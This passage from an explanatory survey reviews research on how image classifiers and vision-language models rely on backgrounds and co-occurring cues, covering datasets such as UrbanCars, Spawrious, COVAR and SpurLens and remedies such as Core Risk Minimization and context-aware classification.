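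The network has to classify a car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck or van. The car is in the centre, pasted onto an urban background, such as an alley, or a country one, such as a forest road. To its right is a second object, which is also urban, such as a fire hydrant, or country, such as a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. In the test pictures, each matches half the time.

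The odds calculation from the dogsled example predicts what should happen. Each cue has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If both match the car, they multiply the odds of the right answer by 361. If only one matches, they cancel out, and if neither matches, they divide the odds by 361. These are the results for an ordinary ResNet-50, with accuracies calculated from the drops that Li and colleagues report:

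| Background | Other object | Share of training pictures | Factor for the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 361 | about 99% |
| does not match | matches | 4.75% | 1 | 82.3% |
| matches | does not match | 4.75% | 1 | 86.4% |
| does not match | does not match | 0.25% | 1/361 | 28.4% |

The network is right more than 80% of the time when the cues cancel out and it has only the car to go by. It does much worse than guessing when both cues mislead it, although the car is just as visible. A test that changed only the background would have shown a drop of 15 points and left most of the problem undetected.

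Correcting a network's reliance on one cue, such as the background, can make it rely more on another, such as a nearby object. Li and colleagues tested GroupDRO, which reweights the training pictures using labels for their backgrounds. It reduced the accuracy drop for unusual backgrounds from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop for unusual objects grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. With labels for both cues, GroupDRO reduced both drops, but average accuracy, weighted by the training frequencies, fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. Their own method trains separate last layers on pictures with different cues altered. It kept average accuracy at 96.7%, with a drop of 5.9 points when both cues were misleading, but it requires researchers to know in advance which kinds of cues to alter.

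It is less certain that this trade-off matters much for web-sourced pictures. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the validation pictures of cartons raised a network's accuracy on them by 30 points after ordinary training of the last layer and by 36 points after training on replaced backgrounds. The larger increase suggests that the second network relied more on the watermark, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference amounts to three pictures. Training on replaced backgrounds also did little to reduce reliance on backgrounds, since the ImageNet-9 background gap fell only from 5.2 points to 4.7.

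Spawrious uses synthetic pictures of dog breeds. Each breed has its own type of background in the training pictures and a different one in the test pictures. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) reports that a ConvNeXt trained on Spawrious got 99.9% accuracy on validation pictures with the training backgrounds and 43.2% on the test pictures. A network given only the backgrounds got 2.6% on the test pictures, so predicting the breed from a test background almost always gives the wrong answer.

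Such datasets show clearly whether a correction works, because their makers know the misleading cue and its strength. But the makers chose that strength, so a 95% match between label and background is no evidence of how often snow appears with dogsleds in ImageNet. A method that works when the only misleading cue is a pasted lake may do little for photographs with many weaker cues.

### Core Risk Minimization: noise outside the object

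Instead of collecting new pictures, Singla and colleagues used the heatmaps in Salient ImageNet as masks that mark the core features in each picture. They then trained networks on altered pictures:

altered picture = picture + noise × (1 − mask).

The mask is 1 on the core features, 0 away from them, and between 0 and 1 at the edges, so the object stays clear while random noise covers the rest. Singla and colleagues train the model to minimise the usual loss on these altered pictures, and call the method Core Risk Minimization.

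Networks trained only on noisy pictures became worse at clean ones, so Singla and colleagues left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried a penalty that discourages the network from responding to small changes outside the object. These are the results for a ResNet-50, averaged over four runs:

| Training | Clean pictures | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
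| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| With noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| With the penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| With both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The second column of results shows what Singla and colleagues call core accuracy. Training with noise alone raised it by 7.2 points, but the reported spread between runs was 6.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Combining noise with the penalty raised it by 11.8 points without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. By contrast, training on random backgrounds had made Xiao and colleagues' network less accurate on intact pictures.

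However, both training and testing add noise around the object, so the network may have learned to cope with noise and not with unfamiliar places. Singla and colleagues tried to allow for this by dividing the gap between the last two columns by the largest gap possible for a network with the same overall resistance to noise. That ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.76, but a network trained with noise only outside the object could also improve on this measure. A stronger test would use real photographs of objects in unusual places, like those in FOCUS.

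The method also does little for the classes most strongly tied to their settings. The 15 classes in Hard ImageNet, including dogsled, have no core masks. Singla and colleagues suggest treating the whole image as core when the mask is unknown, but this is the same as ordinary training, so a network would still learn to recognize dogsleds from the snow.

### Should a classifier ignore the setting?

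Core Risk Minimization aims for predictions that depend mainly on the object, but Singla and colleagues concede that the setting can be useful. For example, the flame of a lit match may be so bright that the matchstick is invisible, yet the flame is still good evidence that a matchstick is there.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas object to calling frequent combinations of object and background "spurious correlations", because the term ignores what the background contributes. One of their examples is a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. The plants around it help to identify it, because the species is the most herbivorous of the bears. In another example, however, the background would mislead a classifier, because a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall could be mistaken for a snow leopard.

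Their solution is to classify the object and the whole picture separately. In the 2025 version, a detector first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and scores how object-like each one is. A classifier then labels each box and the whole picture, with a confidence for each label. The program multiplies each box's confidence by that box's score, and the whole picture's confidence by the highest box score, then chooses the label with the largest product.

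As an invented example, suppose the best box around a half-buried sled has a score of 0.8. The classifier labels the box's contents "dogsled" with a confidence of 0.4 and the whole snowy picture "dogsled" with a confidence of 0.9. Multiplying each confidence by the box score gives 0.32 and 0.72, so the program relies on the whole picture. For a clearly visible sled on a lawn, with the same box score, the confidences might be 0.9 for "dogsled" from the box and 0.5 for "lawn mower" from the whole picture. The products are then 0.72 and 0.40, so the program relies on the box.

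Janouskova and colleagues compared the whole picture, the crop and the two combined on several datasets. The results below are for small ConvNeXt networks. For Spawrious and the mushroom species dataset FungiTastic, the network used on crops had also been trained on crops.

| Dataset | Whole picture | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
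| FungiTastic | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Spawrious | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

The combination does at least as well as the whole picture when the setting is reliable, though the improvements are small. It keeps most of the crop's advantage when the setting is misleading. On Spawrious, it scores 11 points lower than ignoring the background does, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a familiar background appears behind the wrong dog.

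The crop lowers accuracy most on Hard ImageNet, where the objects are often small. This is the best evidence in the table for keeping context, but much of the loss occurs because the detector often fails to find the right object. When Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct label, the combination beat the whole picture by up to 4.1 points. Context matters most when an object is hard to find, which is also when a program has the most trouble separating the object from its setting.

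The 2024 paper reports larger gains on ImageNet, where the combination raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.0%. In those tests, the detector was given the correct label for every picture. The classifier wasn't, but in a picture with several objects, a box around the right one already reveals much of the answer. In the 2025 paper, the gain shrank from 4.7 points to 1.0 when the detector wasn't given the label. The 2024 paper also reports that the combination raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a vision-language model for biology, from 18.6% to 37.8% on FungiTastic. The 2025 paper reports only a slight improvement for the same model and dataset.

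Some of the gains come from having two answers to choose from. Janouskova and colleagues checked this in 2024 by combining two networks that both received the whole picture. On FungiTastic, this pair scored 48.5%, about the same as the 48.3% for a network given a crop combined with one given the whole picture. Separating the object from its surroundings did help on a set of Hard ImageNet pictures with unusual backgrounds, where one network of each kind scored 88.8%, compared with 86.6% for two crop networks and 82.9% for two whole-picture networks.

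FungiTastic also provides context from outside the picture by recording the habitat where each mushroom grew. Janouskova and colleagues used the habitat to adjust the network's probabilities for each species, which raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3% on the whole picture and from 44.0% to 48.2% on the crop. The method assumes that the picture and the habitat are independent evidence, as the dogsled example did for snow and dogs. The assumption fails when the picture shows a forest behind the mushroom, because the forest then counts twice. The crop suits the method better in principle, but its gain was less than half a percentage point larger.

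The two sides agree that a classifier shouldn't follow a setting that contradicts a clearly visible object. They disagree about whether to accept some such mistakes in return for better results on ordinary pictures. In 2024, Janouskova and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which uses the whole picture only if the classifier's confidence in the crop is below a threshold. On Spawrious, this rule scored 91.3%, the same as the crop alone. But on FungiTastic it beat using the whole picture alone by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the rule that did best on that dataset's validation pictures.

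Choosing between such rules requires pictures with misleading settings. For Spawrious, Janouskova and colleagues also chose the rule by its validation accuracy, and it got 43.0% on the test pictures, no better than using the whole picture alone. The validation pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the crop had no advantage on them.

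## 2021 to 2026: captioned web images and vision-language models

ObjectNet and FOCUS use settings that were chosen on purpose. In 2021 OpenAI did almost the opposite with CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures and their accompanying text, with no fixed list of classes and no workers voting on the pictures. LAION, a similar public collection, comes in versions with 400 million and about 2 billion pictures. Models trained on pictures paired with text, called vision-language models, now include chatbots that answer questions about photographs.

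### Learning from captions

Besides the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, CLIP has a second one that does the same for a piece of text. Training uses batches of N pictures with their captions. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, set out the loss. For picture j it is

−log [ exp(s(j, j)/τ) / (exp(s(j, 1)/τ) + … + exp(s(j, N)/τ)) ],

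where s(j, k) is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. The loss is small when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A second term does the same in reverse, matching each caption to its picture.

To classify pictures, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dogsled", and the model picks the sentence most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those classes.

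This loss doesn't specify which part of the image is the object either. Suppose a batch has 1,000 captions, one of which is about a dogsled, and 20 of the others also suggest snow. A model that detects only snow can narrow the choice to 21 captions, which lowers the loss for the dogsled picture from 6.9 to about 3.0. But captions can also name the setting. If thousands of them contain "snow", the model may learn to associate the white ground with that word and the wooden frame with "dogsled". ImageNet's labels don't help in this way because "snow" is not one of its 1,000 classes. How well captions help a model separate the object from its setting depends on what people write, and they may not mention snow that is plainly visible.

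### Photographers, uploaders and filters

Dropping the manual check removes one selection step but leaves several others. Photographers still choose what to photograph, uploaders choose what to put online, and caption writers choose the words that accompany each picture.

LAION's makers also used CLIP to filter out pictures that matched their text poorly, and CLIP's similarity score depends partly on the setting. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a picture that CLIP correctly labels "water ouzel", a bird of fast streams, because of the water around the bird.

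Suppose the filter keeps pictures with a similarity of at least 0.30, and a sled on snow scores 0.33, with 0.04 of that coming from the snow. The same sled on grass scores 0.29, so the filter drops it. In the selection formula, the filter's ratio for snow is then above 1, although nobody looked at either picture. A new model trained on the filtered pictures would inherit some of the first model's bias toward snow. This is an inference from how CLIP scores pictures, and confirming it would require counting the settings before and after filtering.

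### Where web-scale training helps

Models trained on captioned web pictures have done better than others on several tests. On FOCUS, CLIP lost less accuracy in uncommon settings than any of the other models, and SigLIP2 got more than twice as many ObjectNet pictures right as a small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The models differ in network as well as training data, so these comparisons can't show how much the data alone contributed.

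A link specific to one dataset may be absent from vision-language models. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, blond hair is more common among women, and classifiers trained on the dataset often recognise it in fewer than half of the blond men. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP had not learned this link. Qwen2-VL, a chatbot model from Alibaba, recognised blond hair in 96.6% of the blond men and 98.3% of the blond women without training for the task.

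Chatbot models also do fairly well on the Tübingen group's photographs of cues without their objects. When asked whether the object was there, four models wrongly answered yes for between 3.2% (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and 12.5% (the open model LLaVA-1.6) of the photographs. A yes-or-no question is easier than a choice among 1,000 classes, and the photographs had been picked to mislead other networks. The cues still raised the error rate, as the same models wrongly answered yes for only 0.3% to 2.2% of randomly chosen pictures without the object.

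### The carton watermark in ImageNet and LAION

Collecting images at web scale cannot remove an association that is common across the web. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark that names a carton factory or a contact person there, so the association between cartons and watermarks probably began with sellers who marked their product photos. The UrbanCars team found similar pictures of cartons in LAION.

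None of ImageNet's 50 validation pictures of cartons has the watermark. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. The team then added a watermark with different Chinese text to every validation picture.

| Network | Training data | Change in accuracy, all classes | Change in accuracy, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 points | +40 points |
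| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's pictures | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +16 |

The first column of changes includes any harm from covering part of the picture. A large network trained only on ImageNet does as well there as the CLIP models, so coping with the text itself does not require varied data. The carton column is a better measure of the link, and the CLIP models gain much less there than the others. They still gain, though, and the model trained on 2 billion pictures gains at least as much as the one trained on 400 million. The difference between 12 and 16 points is only two cartons out of 50 pictures.

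### The 42-model noise test

Among the 42 networks that Singla and colleagues tested with noise, the CLIP transformers, used zero-shot, did worst of all. The score is the one they also used to judge Core Risk Minimization:

relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)),

where C is the accuracy with noise outside the object, S is the accuracy with noise on the object, and m is the mean of the two. A network with accuracies of 35% and 25% would score only 0.17, compared with 0.62 for their ordinary ResNet-50, because noise around the object hurts it almost as much as noise on it.

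On average, the convolutional networks scored 0.41 and the transformers 0.23. Singla and colleagues suggest that the text CLIP uses to represent classes may be another source of vulnerability, but they did not test this.

This result may differ from CLIP's good performance on FOCUS because the two tests change the setting in different ways. FOCUS replaces a familiar place with an unfamiliar one, and web training data probably covers more places. Noise damages the setting without replacing it, which could hurt any model that combines information from the whole picture. The masks also come from the heatmaps of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so they may miss parts of the object that CLIP relies on. FOCUS is the closer test of how CLIP will perform on real photographs.

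### CounterAnimal and the errors behind a drop in accuracy

CounterAnimal, from 2024, was designed to reveal CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. It covers 45 kinds of animals and divides their pictures into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to represent unusual backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues found that one version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. They doubt that backgrounds explain this difference, since the flamingos, for example, also have different poses in the two sets.

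Their method estimates how much each region of a photograph contributes to CLIP's answer. CLIP's image encoder divides the photograph into small square patches. The method groups patches with similar content, blocks one group at a time and records how much the image's similarity to a label drops. A group's importance is the drop from blocking it divided by the sum of the drops for all groups. If blocking the water lowers the similarity by 0.03 and blocking the bird lowers it by 0.01, the water has an importance of 75%.

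Agarwal and colleagues computed such maps for CLIP's wrong answers and compared them with outlines of the animals from another program. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly in the background. Such cases made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures. They therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. Across both sets, about 60% of the errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

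The count probably misses errors caused by the absence of a helpful background, because maps for wrong answers can reveal a misleading background but give little information about a missing one. Suppose CLIP recognises a white grouse partly by the snow around it, and mistakes a grouse on bare rock for a similar species. The map for the wrong answer would highlight the bird, so the error would count as a confusion of look-alikes, even though CLIP might have classified the same bird correctly on snow.

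### New backgrounds for the same objects

Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, provides a way to check this. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

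The same version of CLIP got 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, and the method attributed 15.6% of those errors to the background. These errors cover about 7.5% of all the pictures and can account for less than a third of the lost accuracy, even though the edit was meant to change only the background. Either the editing model also damaged the objects or many errors came from the loss of a helpful setting, and probably both happened. Either way, a small share of errors attributed to the background isn't good evidence that backgrounds matter little.

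COVAR can also be used to compare training data for a fixed type of network. These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14 models, all with the same image resolution. In the last column, the objects were also made smaller.

| Training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Errors attributed to the background | Same, with smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pictures | 56.5% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
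| DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 29.6% |
| DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 30.2% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully filtered collections, such as DataComp-1B, reduce reliance on the background. The table supports this only weakly, since the shares in the third column differ by less than two points. For a smaller network, ViT-B/32, the share was higher with DataComp-1B (23.6%) than with OpenAI's pictures (14.0%), though the DataComp model used a slightly higher resolution. Larger networks don't clearly help either. Among three sizes trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on new backgrounds rose only from 59.7% to 61.6%, and the background's share of the errors stayed between 16% and 18%.

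Object size has a much stronger effect. Making objects smaller nearly doubled the background's share of errors for most models. Fatima and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks trained on ImageNet.

### SpurLens: proposing and ranking cues

A vision-language model can name any object, so researchers cannot list the cues it relies on by going through a fixed set of classes and neurons. SpurLens, a 2025 procedure, instead starts with a list of cues that might matter, generated by a language model.

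For each class, GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of it. Further questions remove candidate cues that are part of the object or cannot exist without it. They also remove cues that, according to GPT-4, nearly all examples of the object have, since the test needs pictures without the cue. This probably excludes some of the strongest links, such as the sea in pictures of a seashore.

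An object detector then searches every picture for each remaining cue. SpurLens ranks the pictures by the detector's confidence and keeps the K highest and the K lowest, with K usually 50 or 100. The chatbot model answers three versions of a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether there is a boat in it. This gives two measures for every cue:

recognition gap = share of objects recognised with the cue − share recognised without it

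false-report gap = share of pictures in which the model reports an absent object, with the cue − the same share without it.

The first uses pictures that contain the object, and the second uses pictures that don't. For each class and model, SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap.

The SpurLens team tested five models on nearly all of COCO's categories. The rates below are averages across those categories, using the strongest cue for each.

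| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without cue | Falsely reported, with cue | Falsely reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest model in the table, though companies have released much stronger ones since. It does better than Qwen2-VL on COCO by both measures, but worse on 100 ImageNet classes. There, its recognition gap is 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL, and its rate of false reports with the cue present is 18.8%, compared with 12.1%. These two models therefore don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

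The models also mention absent objects when nobody asks about them. When the team asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of the pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### Dogsleds in snow and boats at docks

The single-class results show which cues these are. The dogsled pictures come from Hard ImageNet and the boat pictures from COCO. All gaps are in percentage points.

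| Model | Dogsled: recognition gap | Boat: recognition gap | Boat: false-report gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | goggles, 2.0 | oar, 19.5 | sail, 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | jacket, 13.3 | dock, 15.7 | building, 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | snow, 22.0 | buoy, 12.7 | dock, 28.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | snow, 16.7 | dock, 18.7 | dock, 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | goggles, 14.7 | fishing gear, 27.0 | dock, 18.7 |

Snow was also the strongest cue for a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with a recognition gap of 13.3 points for dogsleds. The jacket and goggles belong to the driver or spectators, so they may partly be proxies for cold weather.

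For boats, the dock is the cue and the boat is the object, the reverse of ImageNet's class "dock". Three models reported boats much more often in pictures with a dock than in pictures without one. Some of those reports may be correct, because COCO's workers could have missed a small boat in the distance. The team left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO often shows them without a label. The sail is an odd entry in the table because it is part of a boat, so it is reasonable to report a boat when a sail is visible.

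Snow without a sled rarely led the models to report a dogsled. In random pictures from 99 other ImageNet classes, the largest false-report gap for "dogsled" was 13.3 points, for Qwen2-VL and ski tracks, and the other four models had gaps of 0 to 2.7 points. The models apparently answer yes only when a picture contains something that looks like a sled, or at least a team of dogs, and snow then makes that answer more likely.

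### Chance and close-ups

SpurLens reports the largest of many gaps, which would usually be well above zero even if the gaps were random. With 50 pictures on each side and an accuracy near 90%, a gap has a standard error of about 6 points. The team therefore put the pictures in random order 16 times and took the largest gap, then repeated this and averaged the results.

| Model | Hard ImageNet: strongest cue | Hard ImageNet: random order | COCO: strongest cue | COCO: random order |
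|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

About half of a typical COCO gap could arise by chance. For Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, almost all of the gap could, so its result for goggles is not evidence of a real effect. Llama's 22-point gap for snow is far above its random average of 8.5 and probably reflects a real effect. The team does not give random averages for Qwen3.5 or the GPT-5 model.

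Larger samples would not fix another weakness of the recognition gap, which is that pictures with and without a cue also differ in other ways. GPT-4o-mini's recognition of trucks dropped by 52.4 points without a trailer hitch, but a detector can find a hitch only if the truck is close to the camera. The pictures without one presumably include many distant trucks, which are harder to recognise in any setting. Docks may likewise appear more often with nearby boats. The false-report gap avoids this problem because there is no object whose size could vary.

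The wording of a class name can also widen a gap. Yang and colleagues found that a version of CLIP recognised pictures of the class "baby pacifier" less well when no baby was present. SpurLens found gaps of 40 to 75 points for the same class, with a teething toy as the strongest cue. But "baby pacifier" is a later name for a class that ImageNet calls "nipple", which also covers the teats of feeding bottles. The test therefore marks a model wrong when it is shown a bottle and correctly answers that there is no pacifier.

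### Taking the object out

In a more controlled test, the SpurLens team used Hard ImageNet's object outlines to remove the patches containing the object from each picture, then asked the model whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL answered yes for 50.2% of the pictures with the strongest cue and 37.2% of those without it, compared with 6.6% of the time for a black picture. The rate without the cue was presumably still well above the black-picture rate because the rest of the object's usual setting remained.

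In this test, the strongest cue for dogsleds was a collar. When a collar was visible, the three models were 33 to 45 percentage points more likely to report a sled that was not in the image. A collar suggests a dog near the camera, and dogs are part of the definition of a dogsled, so the false reports came from the cue that could most reasonably be expected to indicate one.

Missing patches may still reveal the object's outline, as black silhouettes did in ImageNet-9. The team removed a howler monkey from a picture and asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with it. Its answer described an ordinary scene of branches and leaves, which is somewhat reassuring, though the result comes from only one picture.

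Waterbirds provides a different kind of control because its makers pasted every bird onto its background. Given a definition of "waterbird", Qwen2-VL recognised 94.6% of the waterbirds over water and 81.4% over land. It correctly rejected 96.0% of the land birds over land but only 64.0% over water. Rough edges from the pasting can't explain the difference, since all four groups have them. The SpurLens team gives these results little weight because the pictures are artificial, and the word "water" in the question may itself have led the model to respond to the water in the background.

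### Warnings and retraining

The simplest remedy is to describe the problem in the prompt. The SpurLens team tried several prompts on Hard ImageNet and on the Tübingen group's photographs. Naming the most misleading cue lowered Qwen2-VL's false reports from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition of objects without their usual cue also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. A prompt to look for key details and beware of misleading backgrounds raised false reports to 16.4%. No prompt came close to closing the gaps, and mostly the prompts changed how often the model answered yes.

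The team concludes that the problem lies largely in the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers, before any language is involved. They trained simple classifiers on those numbers for the 15 Hard ImageNet classes and found an average recognition gap of 8.2 points, similar to that of the whole model. But the classifiers were trained on ImageNet pictures, in which dogsleds already tended to appear with snow, so the classifiers themselves could have learned the link. The gaps for individual classes also correlated only weakly with those for Qwen2-VL (0.25).

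The numbers CLIP computes from an image seem to contain more information about the object than the model uses. Yang and colleagues left CLIP's two main networks unchanged and retrained only the final layers, which make images and text comparable. They added loss terms that pushed apart examples with different spurious cues. On Waterbirds, compared with ordinary retraining, this raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background by 23 points in a CLIP model based on ResNet-50 and by 32 points in one based on a transformer. Average accuracy was the same.

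Yang and colleagues' method finds candidate cues automatically by comparing accuracy with and without each one, but a person still has to judge which are spurious. For example, accuracy may fall on boats without water and on taxis that aren't yellow. The researchers treat water as a spurious cue, but yellow as a legitimate feature that the model overemphasises.
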